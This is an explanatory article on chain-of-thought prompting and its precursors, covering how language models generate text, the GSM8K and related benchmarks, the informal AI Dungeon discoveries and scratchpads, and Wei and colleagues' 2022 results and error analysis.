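# Chain-of-thought, least-to-most and ReAct prompting: how they work and what their gains depend on

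## What does it mean to prompt a language model?

Chain-of-thought, least-to-most and ReAct prompting are three methods from 2022 for wording the input to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that the model writes something useful before it answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps in ordinary language. In least-to-most prompting, it splits a problem into easier subproblems and solves them in order. In ReAct prompting, it alternates written thoughts with actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and receives the results as further text.

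Research on these prompting methods has focused on three questions: what the methods do, given that a prompt does not change the model itself; what their gains depend on; and whether the reasoning the model shows is the reasoning it used, a property researchers call faithfulness. Answering these questions requires a rough picture of how a language model produces text.

### One token at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Google's dialogue model LaMDA, for instance, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its training text of 1.56 trillion words came to 2.81 trillion tokens, according to *LaMDA* (2022).

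Producing text is a loop, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, a set of university lecture notes, write down in three lines. Start with some text. Choose a next token using the model's probabilities. Append that token to the text and go back to the second step. The probability of a whole passage is then a product, with each token conditioned on everything before it:

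P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model's output becomes part of its input, and all three prompting methods make use of this. Suppose the text so far asks for 17 × 24. If the next token has to start the answer, the model must get to 408 from the question alone. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

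The same loop carries mistakes forward. If the model had written 350 instead of 340, every later token would have been conditioned on 350. A model can still correct itself by writing that the last line was wrong and starting again. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that models generating text this way "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", which was a fair description of the models of 2021. Reasoning models, which mostly get their habit of long reasoning from further training, often do correct themselves.

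### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that are set during training. Researchers usually measure a model's size, or scale, by how many parameters it has. There is no agreed size at which a language model counts as "large", but *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) puts the threshold at roughly 10 billion parameters.

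Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that comes next in the text. Pretraining LaMDA took about 58 days on 1,024 specialised chips.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, narrower set of examples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub and called the result Codex. They then gave the models 164 small programming problems and ran each program to see if it worked. With one attempt per problem, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of them, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%.

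Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks, each written as an instruction with a good response, so that the model learns to carry out requests in general. One such project at Google used about 1,800 tasks, according to Huang and Chang's 2022 survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying example responses. A person or a program scores these outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

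### Prompts with and without exemplars

A prompt is the text a language model is given before it starts generating. Changing the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning updates them. Because prompting involves no training, a prompt might need only three examples of a new task, while fine-tuning could take thousands.

A prompt for naming capital cities, a task that needs no reasoning, could read "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Kenya:". The most likely continuation is "Nairobi", because it completes the pattern. The two solved cases are exemplars, and prompting with a few of them is few-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting leaves them out and asks only for the capital of Kenya. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) classes both as in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the task from the prompt with no update to its parameters.

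Zero-shot prompts work less well on a model that has only been pretrained. A question about Kenya's capital might be the first line of a quiz, in which case the most likely continuation is another question. Exemplars indicate what kind of text this is and what form an answer takes. Instruction tuning provides much of this guidance in advance, so people who use today's chatbots rarely include exemplars.

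In standard prompting, the exemplars show only questions and final answers, as in the example with the capitals. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used it as the baseline for their method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Most of the comparisons from 2022 likewise test the same model with and without written steps in the prompt, keeping the questions there much the same. Standard prompting did well on simple question answering but poorly on tasks that take several steps, where larger models often did not do much better.

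Small changes to a few-shot prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding on SST-2, a test in which the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the examples in the prompt moved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best result then known. A score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a gain of a few points from a new prompting method may just be luck with the examples.

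Huang and Chang go further, concluding from the unchanged parameters that prompting can bring out a model's reasoning ability or make better use of it, but cannot improve it. This depends partly on what "improve" means, since someone who sees only the answers will call the model better if more of them are right. But the distinction is useful because a prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training, which is a reason to expect the same prompt to help one model and do nothing for another.

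### Choosing the next token

The model returns a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one of those tokens. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt then gives the same text on every run. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments.

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable passage. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If the best continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the best one after B has 0.9, the passage starting with B is more probable (0.36 versus 0.30), but greedy decoding misses that passage because it picks A first.

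The alternative is to draw the token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

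The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets at a problem. Cobbe and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for one attempt and 0.7 for a hundred. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with a small version of Codex, which did best at 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so they are more likely to include a correct one. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

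That second figure counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred programs works, and running tests identifies the working program. A math word problem has no such tests, so a hundred different answers are of little use without some way to choose among them. One way, called self-consistency, is to take the most common answer.

### The test sets

Four question sets come up repeatedly. Researchers mostly score them by exact match, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match.

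GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems that Cobbe and colleagues paid people to write, with 1,000 set aside for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical one: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72. The problems were surprisingly hard for the models of the time. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend from fine-tuned GPT-3 models and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They called the extrapolation naive, and it assumed that only size would change.

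MATH-500 is harder. It is a random sample of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* when they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set to have more to train on, and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. They also warned that people discuss MATH problems online, so some were probably in the pretraining data. The same risk applies to any public test set and grows as the set gets older.

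BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning more broadly, with 23 tasks that include logical deduction, sorting words and working out dates. They come from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 contributors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the selectors kept tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater, and ended up with 6,511 questions. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing gets about half of them right, and that some questions have shortcuts. For example, in a task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% overall.

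*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a system can combine facts from different places. Crowd workers wrote its questions, about 113,000 in all, most of which need two Wikipedia articles. One asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a basketball tournament, plays for. The article on the tournament names the player, Buddy Hield, and the article on Hield names the team. Finding the articles is much of the difficulty. The system Yang and colleagues tested got 45% of answers exactly right when it received the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight others, and 25% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Some questions are flawed. In a sample of 100, about 6% needed only one paragraph and 2% had no answer.

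Exact match is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it has two limitations. It marks a correct answer wrong if the wording differs, which matters for HotpotQA, where answers are names and phrases, but hardly at all for GSM8K, where they are numbers. It also checks only the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and exact match gives these full credit. A rise in accuracy is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that the model's reasoning steps have improved.

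### The models of 2022

The papers that introduced the three methods drew on a handful of model families from OpenAI and Google. These are the versions that Wei and colleagues tested:

| Family | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 175 billion |
| Codex | OpenAI | not given |
| LaMDA | Google | 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion, 137 billion |
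| PaLM | Google | 8 billion, 62 billion, 540 billion |

The sizes given for the GPT-3 models are partly guesses. OpenAI offered the models under names such as text-davinci-002, and Wei and colleagues wrote only that these "presumably" matched the published sizes of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. They also used code-davinci-002, a commercial Codex model that may not have the 12 billion parameters of the Codex that Chen and colleagues described. This uncertainty complicates any claim about the effect of size. Comparisons within a model family are safer than comparisons across families, because GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM also differed in their training data and in the training that followed.

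All of these models were superseded long ago. Their scores show what the methods did for models that usually answered immediately unless prompted otherwise. Many current models write out their reasoning by default, so prompting them to do so may help much less.

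## Who first had language models write out their steps?

Researchers trained models to write out their steps more than four years before chain-of-thought prompting. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Wang Ling and three colleagues trained a model from scratch on algebra problems paired with rationales, short explanations in ordinary language of how to reach the answer. Much other research on word problems had models translate the question into a formal language, such as an equation. Wei and colleagues credit Ling's team with pioneering the use of ordinary language instead.

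One question in AQuA, the set of multiple-choice algebra problems that came out of Ling's project, asks how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. In the rationale, there are 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, which makes 9 + 90 × 2 + 401 × 3 = 1,392 keystrokes. Wei and colleagues later used four solved problems from AQuA's training set as exemplars in their prompts.

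In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model, on the written solutions in GSM8K. They also trained a verifier, a separate model that estimates whether a solution is correct, so that the system could write many solutions and submit the one with the highest score. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on problems from the set, against 60% for a small sample of children aged 9 to 12. (The writer Gwern reproduces the announcement in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of links on models that reason in writing.) The drawback was that each new kind of problem would need its own written solutions.

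### The AI Dungeon discovery

By then people had been getting GPT-3 to write out steps for over a year without training anything. The Utah startup Latitude launched the text adventure AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types an action or a line of dialogue, and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful commercial model, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. Players could then talk to GPT-3 through the game's characters.

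Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when asked directly for the answer. But players and other early users found that they could prompt it to solve such problems by setting up a dialogue with a fictional character, who then worked through the problem step by step. Gwern's directory of examples lists two tweets from July 17, 2020, and several anonymous posts from the forum 4chan, including one featuring Holo, a wise wolf, and another featuring Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

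Gwern guessed that GPT-3 didn't write out its steps unasked because people rarely show their work in the kind of text it learned from. In that text, an answer usually follows a sum, so the model produced an answer immediately. When the prompt has a character in the middle of explaining something, an explanation becomes the more likely continuation.

It's hard to know how reliably the trick worked. Gwern says only that GPT-3 "could be coaxed" into right answers and gives no success rate. People also tend to post conversations that went well, so their posts can show that the model sometimes succeeded, but not how often.

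In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Zachary Robertson describes using AI Dungeon to have GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. He first asked the model how to do this recursively, by repeating one small operation on whatever is left of the list, and corrected it when it explained a step badly. He then ran two instances of GPT-3, one to return the first item of the list and the other to keep a running total. For the list 4, 7, 5, the totals would be 4, 11 and 16, with at most one addition per step.

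Robertson reported that the instance that kept the total made mistakes at first and struggled with large numbers. In one full run, he had to discard two replies that contained no answer and have the model try again. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless reply about a function called "recursive_sum()". Robertson answered that the reader had given up too quickly and could have taught the model by responding. Another commenter worried that the most impressive demonstrations would be those where it is hardest to see how much of the work the human is doing.

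The worry applies to Robertson's own demonstration, because he chose the procedure, passed results between the instances and decided which replies to throw away.

Others found similar techniques. Robertson's slides from the same year, *GPT3*, list "chaining", or breaking questions up, as a form of prompt engineering. An undated blog post, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, recommends asking the model to show its work, as one would ask a student. Its example is judging which products would sell to startups.

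Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell took up the idea in a 2021 academic paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued for treating prompts as natural language and drawing on what stories and familiar cultural references can convey, much as the AI Dungeon players did with their characters. Some of their prompts encouraged a model to break a problem down before answering. They also proposed the metaprompt, a general prompt that leads the model to write its own prompt for a given task. Like the players, they used only prompts, without training the model. The later phrase "Let's think step by step" is a prompt of the same kind.

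### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, measured the effect of written steps on tasks with exact procedures. In December 2021 this team, mostly at Google, proposed letting a model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before its answer. For addition, they wrote out the method that children learn at school. The scratchpad for 29 + 57 has four lines, with the carried digit after "C:" and spaces between digits so that each digit is its own token:

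| Line in the scratchpad | What it records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The full sum, with nothing carried yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 in front of the 6 |
| 0 8 6 | The final carry, 0, goes in front |

The model then gives the answer, 86. Each line is one small step from the line before it, so the model never has to add more than one column at a time.

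In the addition experiment, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters to use this format, training them on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. Models with scratchpads could do the task above a certain size, while models trained on the same kind of sums without scratchpads failed at every size. The team also tested the models on longer numbers, of nine and ten digits. Models without scratchpads failed completely on these, while models with scratchpads did better the larger they were. This is decent evidence that the scratchpad models had learned some of the procedure rather than just memorising sums.

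Nye and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting on two other tasks. In one, the model evaluated polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, by working out each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then adding them. In the other, it predicted the output of short artificial Python programs by writing down the value of each variable after every line.

| Task | How the model learned the format | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
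|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Four exemplars | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Python programs | Three exemplars | 11% | 26.5% |
| Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |

The two polynomial rows are not a fair comparison of prompting with fine-tuning, because the prompted model had 137 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one 8 billion. The prompted model scored 26.5% only because Nye and colleagues changed the scoring rule to accept a wrong variable name that it kept using in its last line. Under the original rule, its score would have been near zero.

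Scratchpads did not always help. When the team fine-tuned on only 374 programming problems written by people, the model with a scratchpad got 5% right and the model that answered directly got 10%. When the team also trained on programs that the model itself had generated, the scratchpad results improved and the direct answers got worse. Writing out every step of a real program is harder to learn and apparently takes more examples.

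### Chain of thought and the argument over credit

By the end of 2021, researchers had published results from prompting a model with worked steps, but the steps were in a rigid notation that somebody had to design for each task. Wei and colleagues, who posted the first version of their paper on January 28, 2022, replaced the notation with ordinary sentences. They took a normal few-shot prompt and wrote the reasoning into each exemplar before its answer. They used the same eight exemplars for six collections of math word problems and wrote others for symbolic puzzles and common-sense questions. With a calculator correcting the arithmetic, prompting with the eight exemplars did about as well on GSM8K as fine-tuning GPT-3 on 500 examples. They also tested all five sizes of LaMDA, and the 4chan posters had no way to compare model sizes like this.

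"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) also introduced the name "chain of thought". Wei and his colleagues recognized that the written steps could be called a solution, but they preferred "chain of thought" because the steps imitate the process of arriving at an answer, whereas solutions and explanations usually come after one.

In the first version, Wei and colleagues also list earlier methods that relied on fine-tuning and then call their own work "the first to use a prompting-based approach" to bring out reasoning in large off-the-shelf models. They dropped that sentence from the main text of the final version. They cite Ling's team only in passing in the first version, for work on "inducing programs", but in the final version they credit it with pioneering rationales in natural language. These changes give the earlier researchers more credit, though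 Wei and colleagues don't explain them in either version.

Wei and colleagues' original claim was too broad. Nye and colleagues had reported few-shot results about two months earlier, so the claim holds only if evaluating polynomials and tracing programs don't count as reasoning. Wei and colleagues openly discussed Nye's scratchpads as one of the two closest precedents, and Maarten Bosma was an author of both papers. They gave less credit to the informal discoveries. The main text of neither version mentions AI Dungeon, and both versions cite Reynolds and McDonell only on how much results vary with the prompt.

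The journalist Alex Reisner sided with the players in "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", published in The Atlantic in April 2026. In his summary of the article, he says the industry is "just copying a trick" that the gamers invented. He has a good case that the players were first, at least for prompting, because the 4chan posts came well before the academic papers on it. But the earlier date doesn't show that the researchers copied them. Gwern, who has long argued that the players came first, writes that academic groups "rediscovered" the method, and the Google researchers had a much nearer source in their own colleagues' scratchpads. Several groups could easily have had the idea independently, since math teachers already ask students to show their work.

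## How does chain-of-thought prompting work, and what did the first tests find?

Wei and colleagues introduce the method with two word problems. In the first, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, which gives him 11. The prompt includes this problem and its solution as an exemplar. In the second, which the model has to solve, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The correct answer is 9.

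With standard prompting, the exemplar answers the tennis-ball question with only "The answer is 11." The model followed this pattern and answered 27 to the apple question. With chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplar shows the working before the answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given this exemplar, the model wrote that using 20 apples left 23 − 20 = 3, that buying 6 more made 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer was 9.

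The only difference between the prompts is that each exemplar goes from a pair, (input, output), to a triple, (input, chain of thought, output). Neither prompt contains an instruction to reason, and neither method involves any training. If x is the new question, c the chain and y the answer, the two procedures are:

- Standard prompting: generate y from P(y | exemplars, x).
- Chain-of-thought prompting: generate c from P(c | exemplars, x), then y from P(y | exemplars, x, c).

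The chain also helps a reader find where the model went wrong, because a wrong chain often contains a visible mistake and the answer 27 alone does not show one. Wei and colleagues claimed only that a chain suggests how the model "might have arrived" at its answer.

### Eight exemplars for four test sets

The tennis ball problem is an illustration and isn't among the eight exemplars that Wei and colleagues list for math problems. Those are about trees, parked cars, chocolates, lollipops, toys, computers, golf balls and bagels. In one of them, a server room starts with nine computers and gets five more each day from Monday to Thursday. The chain of thought calculates 5 × 4 = 20 and then 9 + 20 = 29. The exemplars take only one or two steps, while GSM8K problems take up to eight, so the model often has to write a longer chain than any in its prompt.

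The researchers wrote these chains by hand and didn't tune the wording to raise the score. They stopped at eight because that was about all that would fit in a 1,024-token input.

The final version of the paper includes five sets of math problems. It uses the same eight exemplars for GSM8K, SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS (a collection of four older sets), and different ones for AQuA. Reusing one prompt leaves less room to fit it to a particular test.

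The team tested LaMDA with the exemplars shuffled into five orders and averaged the results. The scores hardly varied, so to save computing they ran every other model with a single order. The main figures for GPT-3, Codex and PaLM therefore come from one run each.

### Math word problems

The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest models, first with standard prompting and then with chain of thought. The last column gives the best earlier result from a system trained for the task.

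| Test set | GPT-3 175B | Codex | PaLM 540B | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.6 → 46.9 | 19.7 → 63.1 | 17.9 → 56.9 | 55 |
| SVAMP | 65.7 → 68.9 | 69.9 → 76.4 | 69.4 → 79.0 | 57.4 |
| ASDiv | 70.3 → 71.3 | 74.0 → 80.4 | 72.1 → 73.9 | 75.3 |
| AQuA | 24.8 → 35.8 | 29.5 → 45.3 | 25.2 → 35.8 | 37.9 |
| MAWPS | 72.7 → 87.1 | 78.7 → 92.6 | 79.2 → 93.3 | 88.4 |

The gains on GSM8K are far too large to be explained by a lucky choice of exemplars. PaLM solved roughly 500 more of the 1,319 test problems when its prompt included chains of thought.

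The comparison with the trained system, OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier, is much closer. PaLM beat it by 1.9 points, or about 25 problems, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's system also had a calculator, so Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, gave PaLM one too and reported 58%. PaLM still had the advantage of about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. GPT-3 itself reached 46.9% with chain of thought, compared with 33% from fine-tuning without a verifier and 55% with one. This comparison is also imperfect, because the GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues prompted had been through extra training to follow instructions.

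So PaLM's claim to a new record on GSM8K was weak, though Codex, added in a later version of the paper, scored well above 55%. More importantly, Wei and colleagues got these results by writing only eight solutions, whereas OpenAI had paid people to write thousands.

On SVAMP, standard prompting had already beaten the best trained system, so that record did not depend on chain of thought. AQuA questions have five options, so random guessing scores about 20%, and standard prompting did only slightly better. With chain of thought, the largest LaMDA model's AQuA score fell from 25.5% to 20.6%.

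The gains mostly disappear on problems that take a single step. SingleOp, the easiest part of MAWPS, has questions such as how many bottle caps are in a box if there were 7 and Linda adds 7 more. With chain of thought, GPT-3's accuracy on these fell from 90.9% to 88.8% and Codex's from 93.1% to 91.8%, while PaLM's stayed at 94.1%. The drops are small, about 12 problems out of 562 for GPT-3, and the models had little room to improve.

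MultiArith, another part of MAWPS, contains problems that take several steps to solve. In a typical one, a cafeteria has 42 red apples and 7 green ones, 9 students each want one, and the solver must work out how many are left over. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on MultiArith from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3's from 33.8% to 91.7%. The MAWPS score is the average of its four parts, and MultiArith accounts for more than nine-tenths of PaLM's gain in that average.

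Wei and colleagues concluded from results like these that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and standard prompting improves little as models get larger. Model size mattered a lot, as small models often did worse with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting.

### Common sense and letter puzzles

Part of the appeal of ordinary language is that it isn't tied to arithmetic. The team tried the method on five tasks that call for everyday knowledge:

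| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-3 175B | Codex | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Pick the sensible answer from a list | 79.5 → 73.5 | 82.3 → 77.9 | 78.1 → 79.9 |
| StrategyQA | Answer yes or no by combining facts | 65.9 → 65.4 | 67.1 → 73.2 | 68.6 → 77.8 |
| Date Understanding | Work out a date from a description | 43.8 → 52.1 | 49.0 → 64.8 | 49.0 → 65.3 |
| Sports Understanding | Judge if a sentence about sport is plausible | 69.6 → 82.4 | 71.7 → 98.5 | 80.5 → 95.4 |
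| SayCan | Turn a request into a plan for a robot | 81.7 → 87.5 | 85.8 → 88.3 | 80.8 → 91.7 |

The paper gives PaLM's score on StrategyQA with chain-of-thought prompting as 75.6% in the main text but 77.8% in the full results table. Both are well above the earlier best of 69.4%.

Sports Understanding had some of the largest gains. In one test sentence, João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. The chain of thought is that Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is part of American football, so the sentence is implausible. Each fact is easy to recall, and comparing them is easy once both are written down. PaLM scored 95.4%, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast who answered without looking anything up.

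On CommonsenseQA, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of two of the three models, GPT-3 by 6 points and Codex by more than 4. The chains suggest a reason. When asked where one is likely to find a hamburger, LaMDA wrote that the answer must be a place where hamburgers are found and that, of the options, only fast food restaurants serve them. This restates the question and then picks an answer, with no intermediate result for the model to build on, so it's hard to see how the extra text could help.

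Wei and colleagues present GPT-3's results on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA as the only exceptions to the gains across LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM, but LaMDA's drop on AQuA is another exception.

SayCan has only 120 requests, so PaLM's gain of 11 points amounts to 13 requests. In this task the chain is a short explanation before the plan, and sometimes the explanation is wrong. Asked for something salty, PaLM selected a lime soda and then produced a correct plan for fetching it.

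The last two tasks are artificial puzzles, which let the team control how many steps a question takes. In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model says whether it is still heads up.

On two-word names, PaLM 540B scored 7.6% with standard prompting and nearly 100% with chain of thought. PaLM could already solve the coin-flip task with two people using standard prompting, but LaMDA's largest model scored 49.0%, no better than guessing. Chain of thought raised LaMDA's score to 99.6%.

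Wei and colleagues call these toy tasks because the exemplars already contain the complete method and the model only has to repeat it with new names. In a harder test, the exemplars still had two words or two people, but the questions had three or four. Standard prompting failed at both puzzles. With chain of thought, PaLM got 94.8% on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names, so it could extend the method beyond its exemplars, though less accurately on the longer names.

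PaLM's accuracy drops more at four words than random errors on individual words would explain. If PaLM handled each word independently, 94.8% accuracy on three words would imply about 98.2% accuracy per word, and therefore about 93% on four words, but it scored 63.0%. Something about the longer problem itself caused the additional errors, perhaps its distance from the two-word pattern in the prompt. LaMDA's accuracy fell much further, from 77.5% on two words to 13.5% on four.

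### Does it matter who writes the exemplars?

A prompt that works only in its inventor's wording would be of limited use. To check this, two more of the paper's authors independently wrote chains for the same eight math problems. The original writer, Annotator A, also produced a terser version, and the team drew three further sets of eight exemplars at random from the short, easy problems in GSM8K's training data. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning had written the solutions to those. Queries to GPT-3 and PaLM were expensive, so these tests used LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter model:

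| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Annotator A (original) | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Annotator B | 15.5 | 58.2 |
| Annotator C | 17.6 | 60.1 |
| Annotator A, concise | 11.1 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K exemplars, first set | 12.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K exemplars, second set | 12.7 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K exemplars, third set | 12.6 | 54.2 |

Every version beat standard prompting on both sets, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one person's style. The size of the gain on GSM8K did vary with style, from 4.6 points with the concise chains to 11.1 with Annotator C's, and nobody would have known in advance that C's were the best. The original exemplars performed about average, so there's no sign that Wei and colleagues picked unusually good ones for their main results.

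The gains from chain-of-thought prompting generally held as the number of exemplars varied, and standard prompting did not catch up when given 16 exemplars instead of 8. On GSM8K, exemplars that replaced the reasoning with only an equation or a row of dots, or put the reasoning after the answer, did no better than standard prompting.

The coin-flip task was much more sensitive to the choice of exemplars. LaMDA got 99.6% with Annotator A's chains, 77.5% with B's and 71.4% with C's. The order of the exemplars also mattered a great deal with C's chains, where the standard deviation across five orders was 11.1 points, compared with 0.3 for A's. Wei and colleagues suspect a known problem: when a task has only a few possible answers, a run of exemplars with the same answer pushes the model toward that answer. The paper lists A's exemplars with four "no" answers in a row, but A's chains were reliable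 in all five orders, so a well-written chain can apparently overcome this problem.

An even starker example is reversing a list of five items, a task that appeared in the first version of the paper but not the final one. Two co-authors tried their best and couldn't write chains that got a model to do it, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. A failed attempt at chain-of-thought prompting is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

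Exemplars matter less for newer models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the eight original exemplars and several other selections on models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, always with an added instruction to reason step by step. Once a scoring flaw was fixed, exemplars mostly made no difference or did slight harm, both on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems. The flaw had made exemplars seem to help on GSM8K, because the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer and did not look in the box where models without exemplars tended to put it, as instructed.

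Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the exemplars with "XXX" and found little or no loss of accuracy for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 72 billion parameters. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still did substantially better with exemplars. This fits the idea that the exemplars of 2022 mainly served to get a model to write out its steps, so a model that does this on request doesn't need them. Both sides of the comparison included written reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributes.

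### Reading the chains

To see how good the reasoning was, Wei and colleagues read 100 of LaMDA's chains of thought on GSM8K problems, 50 that led to a right answer and 50 that led to a wrong one.

Nearly all of the chains behind right answers were sound. The exceptions reached the right number by luck. In one problem, a third of 36 sunbathing penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then gave 12 as the answer without doing the subtraction, which also gives 12.

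The main text of the final version reports two of these lucky chains, while the appendix and the first version report one. The appendix also gives two different counts of imperfect chains, seven in a table caption and six in the text. The team thanks a reader, Sid Maxwell, for pointing out a mistake in the error analysis, so they may have corrected the main text and missed the appendix, but they don't explain the difference.

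Their marking was also fairly generous. In a problem where a third of 60 workers quit, LaMDA wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40", and the team counted this as correct logic with an imperfect equation. A stricter marker would have found more errors, though probably few that would change the overall findings.

The result holds only for questions with open answers. When any number is possible, a flawed chain rarely produces the right one by chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this happens much more easily with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which make up most of the tasks in their common-sense tests.

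Even when a chain contains an error, the error often doesn't matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 more recent responses in which the final answer was right but the written reasoning had a mistake. In eight, the mistake was in a line of exploration or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven had mistakes in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. All of these checks concern whether the reasoning is valid, and reading the chain can't show whether that reasoning actually produced the answer.

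Of LaMDA's 50 wrong answers, 23 came from chains that were almost right:

| Error | Chains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 4 | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 (it is 600) |
| Wrong number in an equation | 8 | Multiplying 15 hours a week by 30 instead of 50 weeks |
| One step missing | 11 | Finding that a second recipe has 40 instructions but not adding the first recipe's 20 |

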